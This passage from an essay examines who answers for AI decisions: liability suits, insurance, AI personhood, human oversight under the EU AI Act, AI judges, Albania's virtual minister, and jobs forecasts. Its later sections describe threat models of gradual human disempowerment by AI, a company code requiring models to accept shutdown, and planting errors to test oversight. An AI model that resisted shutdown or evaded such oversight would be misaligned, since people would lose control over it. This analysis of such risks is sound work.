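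The state wants the court to make OpenAI return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, but the claim on profits and the orders to change seem more likely to affect the company's behaviour.

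Prosecutors and regulators can also pursue individuals. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state named the chief executive and five OpenAI companies as defendants. Both cases show that existing law can hold somebody responsible for AI even if no operator watched each step.

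### What a signature does

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, ask why some work stays inside a firm even when an outside agent could easily do it. Their theory distinguishes how hard a result is to check from whether responsibility for it can be transferred. A firm can hand document scanning to an outside system because errors are easy to find and a contract can say who pays for them. It keeps control of signing off an audit because that responsibility is hard to transfer. Legal work can be split, with agents drafting documents and the law firm keeping responsibility for what it files in court. The distinction matters for whether people keep a permanent role, because easier checking removes only one of the two obstacles to handing work over.

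The law already holds people in some jobs responsible for the accuracy of documents they sign. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison. A company can often reimburse an executive's legal costs, but it can't take on the prison term.

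A signature is useful even when the signer adds no skill, because it gives a particular person a reason to make sure somebody has checked the work. But one signature can cover a great deal of work. The chief executive of a company with a hundred thousand staff signs the same certificate as the head of a small one.

### Nothing to lose

The case for keeping accountability human usually starts from the fact that a machine has nothing to lose. It can't go to prison or worry about its reputation, and its developer can restore it if it is deleted. The other reason given is that victims want someone to answer for what happened. Both reasons depend on a machine's status rather than its ability, so improving its ability doesn't weaken them.

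One solution is a bond. Before an agent starts work, its operator could deposit $10 million that victims could claim if the agent caused harm. Victims could then be paid even if the firm had too few other assets, and whoever put up the money would have a strong reason to monitor the agent. Insurance works similarly, but with a premium instead of a deposit. An insurer that will have to pay for grinder fires can demand records, inspect the workshop or refuse to cover the firm.

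Catalini and colleagues see legal liability as a way to make firms pay for checking. Suppose a $30 check prevents $100 of expected harm, but the firm would bear only $20 of that harm. The firm then skips the check. If the law makes the firm or its insurer bear the full $100, the check is worth paying for. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete on how much risk they can insure, and think a few large underwriters may come to dominate high-stakes work.

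Insurers are divided over whether to cover AI. In 2025 some underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI tools that malfunction, while several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. An insurer can usually count on its customers not all having fires on the same day, but if thousands of firms use the same model, one fault could hit all of them at once. That makes the risk expensive to cover, whether or not a person has formally taken responsibility for each agent.

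The argument from victims' wishes is weaker than it looks. Vincent and his colleagues found that patients wanted the staff or the organisation to account for their actions, so many may be satisfied if an organisation answers for the harm. But those patients had been hurt by people, and victims of a machine might feel differently.

### Could the machine itself be the responsible party?

Companies are already legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Some lawyers have proposed a similar status for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission didn't take up the idea. An AI with its own money could pay compensation, and victims would have someone to sue even if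 they couldn't work out which developer or user was at fault. But a developer could give the AI very little money and leave it with all the liability.

Pope Leo XIV raised a related objection in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)* (Leo XIV, 2026), a speech to scientists and others at the Vatican. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that they have no body and know nothing from within of love, work or responsibility. He warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to "confront a faceless entity" (English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

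Companies may already seem faceless to customers seeking refunds. The Pope's warning is most convincing where personhood would let the people who profit from a machine escape liability, but lawmakers could prevent that by requiring a large bond or by keeping the owners liable as well. His claim that machines experience nothing is a deeper objection. If he is right, a machine can't be sorry or accept blame, but courts routinely hold companies liable even though companies can't do those things either.

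Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, which it lists alongside bodies of water, plants and the weather. It doesn't mention companies, so a firm whose AI agents make nearly all the decisions could still be a legal person there. An Ohio bill would go further by stopping AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

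*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) counted at least nine states that had passed or were considering laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Oklahoma's House had approved its bill 94 to 2. The article calls such laws premature and argues that they close the question permanently. But later legislatures can repeal them, so they protect the human role in accountability only as long as voters and lawmakers want it.

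### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a person to answer for a machine can also harm that person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In the moral version, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

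One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to take over at once in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, and many accounts of the crash blamed pilot error alone, even though automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

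In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road, and prosecutors said she was streaming a television show. She had failed at her job, but it required her to stay alert for hours when she hardly ever had to intervene. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

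Experiments suggest that most people would check machine work badly. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that usually prompted them when they needed to act. When the aid gave no prompt for an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When a prompt contradicted the gauges, most students with the aid followed the prompt.

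Experience helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but even experienced people still miss many. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI. Both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggested grade was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced ones were right 46% of the time and the inexperienced ones 20%.

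These results weaken the case for human checkers in Catalini's model, where the main worry is that an AI checker will share the agent's blind spots. A person who has just seen the agent's answer may share them too. The problem may grow as agents improve. If an agent makes one mistake in a thousand invoices and a clerk reviews 200 a day, the clerk will come across only about one mistake a week and will learn not to expect any.

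### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the best-known legal duty to keep people watching machines. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or mark exams. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Article 14 specifically mentions the risk of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

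Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Under that agreement, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The duty creates a status-based role, but the amount of work depends on what regulators accept as effective checking. A recruitment firm could have one employee approve 2,000 rejections a day, at about 14 seconds each, or have twenty people spend nearly five minutes on each application. The employee working alone would have the legal power to overrule the system but almost no chance to use it, and would be an obvious person to blame if an applicant sued.

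Regulators could plant errors to find out which kind of oversight a firm had. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which occasionally show the operator a false image of a gun or bomb in a bag. If the recruitment firm's overseers let most of the planted errors through, the firm should give them more time, have them judge each application before they see the machine's answer, or stop claiming that they check the machine's work.

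## Public offices and services that people want a person to fill

The recruitment firm's overseers are there to catch errors. If a machine caught more of the planted errors than they did, only the legal duty would keep them in the role. A judge's position is different because someone who loses a case can think the judge got the answer wrong and still accept that the decision was the judge's to make.

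That acceptance is legitimacy, and skill doesn't guarantee it. A mayor can close a street because the town elected her, and a traffic engineer can't, even with a better plan for the town's roads. Similarly, courts pick jurors at random and don't require them to know the law. Experienced lawyers might weigh the evidence more accurately, but a jury exists so that the defendant's fellow citizens decide, and getting better at weighing evidence doesn't make a machine one of them.

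Legitimacy also has practical value. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite earlier research showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If a government replaced its judges with machines the public distrusted, more people might break the law, and the extra policing could use up the savings.

People who want to keep humans in these offices often don't separate two arguments. The first is that the public won't accept a machine, which surveys can test and which may stop being true. The second is that whoever makes the rules should be subject to them and removable by voters, which would still be a reason to keep humans in office even if the public stopped caring about it.

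### Offices that the law reserves for people

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. The section on officers, such as a chief executive, doesn't repeat the requirement. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. If those officers got their analysis from AI agents, a board could approve all of it and still comply with the natural-person rule.

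British law is less strict. The *Companies Act 2006* requires "at least one director who is a natural person", who must be at least 16, and the other directors can be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule requiring every director to be human unless ministers made an exception. As of August 2026 it was in force only for limited purposes. Lawmakers wrote it mainly to stop people from hiding behind chains of companies, so it is weak evidence of their views on machines. In the *Hastings Law Journal*, Imahn Milani Daeenabi argues that American corporations should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones.

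China has the clearest rule for judges. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from deciding any case in a judge's place, "disregarding technology advancement". The rule deliberately ties the role to a judge's status, so better AI can't satisfy it. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. But the court also wants AI to suggest similar past cases, help draft judgments and warn when a decision departs from the usual standards. A busy judge might find it easier to follow the AI than to explain a departure.

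The European Union takes a similar position in the EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024). AI can support a judge, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law but creates no duty, and the binding part of the Act regulates AI for courts as high-risk instead of banning it. The American constitution sets no qualifications for federal judges, and it presumably never occurred to its drafters that a judge might not be human. The requirement that judges be human therefore rests on custom there, rather than on an explicit rule as in China.

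The rules for jurors don't mention machines either, but they exclude them. American federal jurors must be citizens aged at least 18 who have lived in the district for a year and can understand English, according to *Qualifications, Excuses, and Exemptions* from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In England and Wales, under *Qualification for jury service* in the Juries Act 1974, a juror must be on the electoral register, aged 18 to 75, and have lived in the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man for at least five years since turning 13. These conditions are about belonging to the community, and reading English is almost the only skill they require.

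Nearly all of these are ordinary laws or court policies, which a legislature or a court could change.

### Do people think machine judges are fair?

Human judges hold their position for reasons other than following the law more closely than a machine can. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on about thirty American federal judges. The judges received the papers for an appeal in a war crimes case, which varied in whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. They responded more to sympathy than to precedent. The model applied the precedents correctly, as did a group of law students whom most people would not consider qualified to be judges. Whether the model judged better depends on whether judges should always apply the rules exactly or sometimes bend them for the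 person in front of them, a question that more computing power won't answer.

The public mostly prefers human judges, but not overwhelmingly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole and 42% found it acceptable. In 2023 Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,822 people in all. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. They trusted the algorithm least in emotionally complicated cases.

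Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia studied the reasons for this preference. Their participants read about a buyer who was refused a refund for a damaged camera, a defendant who was denied bail, and an offender who received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some read that a person had decided the case, and others that an algorithm had. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the algorithm held a hearing. It also narrowed when participants could understand how the algorithm had reached its decision. According to the study's summary for the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA, 2024), such measures might even eliminate the gap.

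People rated the human judge higher mainly because they expected a more accurate decision and more thorough consideration. Doubts about whether the machine let the parties speak or understood their point of view mattered less. This suggests the preference depends at least partly on skill, so people may change their minds once machines prove more accurate and thorough. However, the participants read short descriptions, had nothing at stake, and took part before ChatGPT existed. Someone facing prison might feel more strongly in either direction.

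A 2024 American study described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also found that people were generally averse to AI judges, though racial and ethnic minorities were less so. One explanation is that people who expect bias from human courts care less about keeping them human. In another experiment, on government decisions, participants rated procedures fairest when an algorithm advised a person who stayed closely involved. But outsiders usually can't see how involved that person is, and human oversight can easily become nominal.

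### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, which covers the contracts that the government awards to companies. Rama said Diella would free public tenders of corruption. The system appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. It had begun that January as an assistant on the website where Albanians apply for official documents.

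Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which is open only to adult citizens, so a program can't hold the office. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Officials still decide what the state buys, what criteria the software applies and whether anyone investigates a complaint. A losing bidder who thinks Diella was unfair therefore has a grievance against the prime minister and his officials. In December 2025 prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

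Diella is weak evidence that voters will accept a machine in office, because it had no authority of its own. But it shows that a government may see an advantage in appearing to hand decisions to a machine, particularly where people distrust the officials who used to make them.

### Weapons and a company's own rules

Some people who want to ban autonomous weapons argue that software can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. Others argue that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Better software could remove the first objection but not the second, and a treaty based only on accuracy might have to allow any weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

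Governments have not yet chosen between these arguments. At a United Nations conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision is far from a guarantee that a person will approve each attack.

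Companies can also build human control into the models they sell. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September for its own models. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

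If it works, such a code protects the office-holder's practical ability to stop the machine, which a law on directors or judges doesn't. But it binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. Customers who find that obedient models leave too many tasks unfinished can also buy from another company.

### Human in name only

The strongest argument against relying on any of these rules is that people could keep every office and still lose control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a machine revolt or any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Their argument has six steps.

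The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing forces them to. People keep these systems in line by voting, complaining and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and officials. If AI takes over that work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes, complaints and purchases count for less. AI would also pursue any harmful goals that the systems already reward, such as getting people to spend more time on an app, more effectively than people have. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to shape the laws they operate under. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and in the worst case can't even secure food and shelter.

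Governments have needed educated workers to tax and motivated soldiers to fight, and Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this need to public schooling and the spread of political rights. States funded mainly by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that drew nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres could withstand a general strike. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government might not need their consent if machines could replace them.

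On this account, people could lose power even if elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues write that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen gradually. An institution bypasses people because their judgment is slow and expensive, and each time, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision. They end up with votes and formal authority but little power. The owner of the coffee-parts firm may already do a harmless version of this if an agent draws up the rota and she signs it without reading it.

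Obvious remedies, such as state payments to people who have lost their wages, can also make things worse. Those people would depend on the government more just as it depended on them less. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that using the state to solve an economic problem may only move the problem from the economy to the state.

### The critics

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's notes on a web forum, accepts that ordinary people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if nobody earns wages, people own the capital, so the income from AI's work goes to them by default. People with money also decide which films, books and news are worth making. The critic finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and honest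 AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. The critic guesses that all of humanity losing power in this way is ten times less likely than either a small group seizing most of it or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend.

The notes contain two further objections. The first is that handing decisions to a machine that reliably serves people's interests may be good for them, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. The second is that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond, which a sudden takeover would not.

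Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide what the taxes are or how to spend them. The monarchy is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, though, because Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649 and James II lost his throne in 1688. Defenders also point out that owning shares protects people only while the state enforces property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody needed workers.

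Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios treat society as sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. That makes a smooth loss of power less likely, though he doesn't show that the opposition would win.

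The disagreement matters less for most people than it may seem. In the outcome the critic considers more likely, a small group of owners and officials keeps control, and everyone else loses influence much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People would still hold the offices, but that would do little to help voters whom the office-holders no longer needed.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A court could similarly record how often its judges depart from AI-written drafts. A rate near zero could mean that the drafts were excellent or that the judges had stopped reading them, so the court would also need to plant some bad drafts to tell which.

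### Customers who prefer a person

No law requires a café to have a human barista, but customers can keep baristas employed by paying for human service. The economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell, of Epoch AI and Stanford, discussed this kind of demand with Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview, *What remains scarce after AGI?*. They call the part of the economy that depends on it the relational sector. AI could take over a doctor's insurance forms and calls to pharmacies without anyone minding, but patients may pay for a person to diagnose and comfort them. Licensing rules separately protect some doctors, lawyers and accountants, whether or not their customers want a person.

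The case for a large relational sector rests on how people spend money when something becomes cheap. The interview cites research by the economist Chad Jones showing that computing's share of the economy has fallen even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If the same happened to everything AI makes, people would spend a smaller share of their income on it and have more left for whatever stayed scarce, such as another person's time. But renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips costs more now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since, because smarter models have made each chip more useful. Imas and Trammell also consider the possibility that owners who keep reinvesting their profits end up with most of the wealth and buy little from anybody. One of them said economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to settle the question.

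Experiments show that people value human work for its own sake. In a study described in the interview, people valued a unique art print much more highly if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies of each, the price of the human print dropped substantially, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Buyers seem to have been paying for an exclusive connection with the artist. In six experiments reported by Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar in 2023, a total of 2,965 participants rated art lower when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human art.

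Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found in 2015 that people also prefer handmade goods to machine-made ones, partly because they feel a handmade object contains the maker's love. Buyers paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to express love, but not when they just wanted the best-performing product. The owner of the coffee-parts firm could therefore charge extra for a hand-painted cup but probably not for a hand-packed gasket. Sellers will also be tempted to pass off machine-made goods as handmade, so if buyers can't tell the difference, the premium depends on a label that somebody has to enforce.

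One informal taxonomy lists jobs that might survive even after AI and robots outperform people at everything. Only some of them are on the list because customers prefer a person.

| Kind of work | Examples | What might keep a person in it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling AI what people want | Project managers, designers | Talking with colleagues and customers |
| Personal services online | Therapists, tutors | Customers' preference, for the best practitioners |
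| Personal services face to face | Nannies, sports coaches, hospice carers | Customers' preference and the cost of robots |
| Final decisions | Judges, legislators, military commanders | Law and distrust of machines |
| Art that draws on the maker's life | Memoirists, singers | Customers' wish for a real person's story |
| Crafts with small markets | Violin makers, restorers | Too few sales to justify a special robot |
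| Varied manual work | Plumbers, dentists | The cost of robots |

Even the protected groups shrink in this account. AI might handle 80–90% of requests for therapy at a fifth to a fiftieth of the price, leaving human therapists as a luxury. It might also produce 95–99% of new writing, music and pictures, although human creators would keep an outsized share of the audience. These numbers are guesses, but they show that even people who expect human work to survive don't expect it to include most of today's jobs.

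### Can enough computing replace the human touch?

Restrepo expects that enough compute would make up for the missing human touch in therapy, as he does in the care of sick children. He asks the reader to imagine an AI system that does everything the world's best therapists do, knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired. Such a system might use too much compute to be practical, but he thinks few people would insist on an ordinary human therapist if they could have the AI.

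This argument is convincing where customers want the effect of human contact. An anxious patient wants to feel less anxious, and a good enough machine may do that better. The argument is less convincing where customers want a particular fact to be true. A father who goes to his daughter's school play doesn't want a better performance by someone else. The buyer of a unique print wants a person to have made it, and no amount of compute can make that true of a print by AI. Restrepo's premise that a finite amount of compute can replace a person is therefore false for such work, and his ceiling on wages doesn't apply to it.

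It is hard to tell in advance whether people want a human as such or want qualities they expect a human to have. People may say they want a human doctor when they really want one who listens, just as participants in the robot-court experiments wanted a human judge largely because they expected a human to be more careful. The preference for human art persisted even when people couldn't see any difference in quality, so it seems more likely to last.

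### How many people could live from this?

Public offices alone can't employ many people. The United States has about half a million elected officials, most of them part-time and local, in a workforce of roughly 170 million. Even if people always filled every one of these offices, they would make up only about 0.3% of workers. Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages up only if there were far more of them than there are elected offices.

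Customers could employ many more. The share of adults who can make a living this way is

e = s × Y / w

where s is the share of all income that goes on wages for work that customers want a person to do, Y is average income per adult, and w is the yearly wage. Suppose w stays at today's average income per adult.

| Average income, compared with today | Share of income spent on such wages | Adults employed |
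|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 1% | 10% |
| 10 times | 5% | 50% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 50% |

In a much richer economy, even a slight preference for work done by people could support half of all adults at today's average income. They would still be poor compared with the owners of AI, though, and if they bargained for higher pay, the same spending would employ fewer of them.

Customers' time is another limit, because an hour with a personal trainer takes an hour of the customer's week. If every adult bought five hours of one-to-one service a week and each worker provided 35, one adult in seven would have a job. To employ half of all adults, everyone would need to buy 17.5 hours a week. Handmade goods avoid this limit, and the art-print experiment suggests that buyers want few copies of each, which would spread the work among many makers. Caring for small children and frail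 old people also takes many hours. Schools, hospitals, nurseries and care homes already employ more than 30 million people in the United States, roughly a fifth of the workforce, but nobody knows how many of those jobs exist because families want a person and how many exist because no machine can do them yet.

The limit on time would matter most if a few people owned nearly everything, because a billionaire has the same number of hours in a week as everyone else. But the rich can still employ many people. In 1900, more than a million people in Britain worked as domestic servants. They worked long hours for low pay and often slept in their employer's attic.

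## What forecasters have predicted and how they have fared

Any estimate of how many people could make a living from work that customers want a person to do is a forecast. People have made forecasts about machines and jobs since the first computers, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to score the forecasts' accuracy.

### Sixty years of predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 computers ran payrolls and played respectable chess, but they couldn't hold a conversation or tidy a room. Simon had also been too optimistic in the late 1950s, when he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took about forty.

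Simon did not expect mass unemployment, though. He argued from comparative advantage that people would still have jobs, with fewer in clerical work and more in personal services. The fact that plenty of people had jobs in 1985 is weak evidence for his argument, because the machines he had in mind didn't exist.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Simon's whole programme was mistaken. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he sorted intelligent activities into four groups. He thought computers could manage rote association and simple formal games, and could get part of the way with complicated games such as chess and go. He thought they could not manage the fourth group, which included solving riddles, translating ordinary language by understanding it, and recognising varied or distorted patterns. Computers now do all three. Dreyfus was mainly attacking programs built from explicit rules,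 and he was largely right that those would fail. But he wrongly assumed that no other method would succeed, as did the economists who thought a computer would never learn to turn left across traffic.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the most famous estimate of jobs at risk from automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then extended those labels to 702 occupations, using features such as how much persuasion or manual dexterity each required. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They said they were estimating what machines could do, and did not forecast how many jobs would be lost, but much of the public took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. American employment grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025.

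Their ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. They gave software developers a 4% chance of automation and roofers 90%. Dominski and colleagues had AI models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do before chatbots and in the period of AI agents. On a 100-point scale, the score rose by 57 points for software developers and by less than 10 for roofers.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated what AI could do. Simon expected far too much, while Dreyfus expected too little, as did Frey and Osborne in the case of software. Errors about employment have been more consistent. People who predicted that jobs would vanish quickly, as Hinton did for radiologists, have mostly been wrong, even when they were nearly right about what the machines could do.

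### 2047 or 2116

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the answer gave a 50% chance by 2116.

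The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job, it is hard to see why they would need another two generations to become surgeons.

The questions were written to exclude one possible explanation for the later date, which is that many researchers believe some roles will stay human even if machines can do the work. A machine might not be allowed to be a judge, for example, even if it could do everything a judge does. Respondents were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Anyone who followed those instructions couldn't have chosen the later date because they expected some roles to be reserved for humans, or hospitals to adopt AI slowly.

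The wording around the questions is a more likely cause. Researchers who got the occupation question had first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they were probably thinking of jobs that are hard to automate. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation date is also unstable. It was 2164 in the 2022 survey and moved by 48 years in about one year, more than a settled belief about human roles should move.

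Part of the gap may come from how analysts turn answers into dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. This matters most for distant dates. Suppose a researcher gives full automation a 10% chance within 40 years and says nothing about later dates. An analyst who assumes the same chance every year will find that the total chance reaches 50% after about 263 years, while one who assumes the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily will get about 103 years.

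Belief in human roles may still have influenced the answers, since people find it hard to think about a priest's or nursery teacher's job without considering whether anyone wants a human to do it. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same researchers both questions, and then asking when people will stop being paid to do each job. Until someone does that, the 2116 forecast is poor evidence that AI researchers expect people to keep a permanent role.

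### What economists expect by 2050

A forecast about AI and jobs combines guesses about what AI will be able to do and how that will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who worked at AI companies, 25 who worked on AI policy, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. The survey took eight hours on average.

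Everyone considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
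- In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The economists on average gave a 14% chance that a panel of experts would judge the rapid scenario the closest match. The superforecasters' average was 12.6% and the public's was 18.1%.

The main measure of work was the labour-force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The US rate was 62.6% in January 2025.

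| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 62% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Some of the fall is due to an ageing population rather than AI. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for different scenarios. The economists expect participation to fall by 7 points to 55% if AI progress is rapid, and by 2.8 points to 59.2% if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. They warn that the two scenarios would also differ in ways other than AI progress, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure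 AI's effect.

These forecasts are mild for such an extreme scenario. Twenty years after machines became better than people at most tasks, more than half of adults would still be working or looking for work. The economists also expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 in the rapid scenario, while Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Labor force participation and unemployment partly measure different things, because people who give up looking for work stop counting as unemployed.

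The income forecasts are more useful for judging the middle reading of a permanent niche, in which most people can live decently from their work. In the economists' median forecasts, workers receive 50% of output in 2050, or 45% if progress is rapid. But rapid progress also makes the economy about 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Multiplying these numbers gives total pay of roughly $24.6 trillion with rapid progress and $21.9 trillion without assuming it, so workers as a group would earn about 13% more despite getting a smaller share. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, and they don't show how the pay would be divided.

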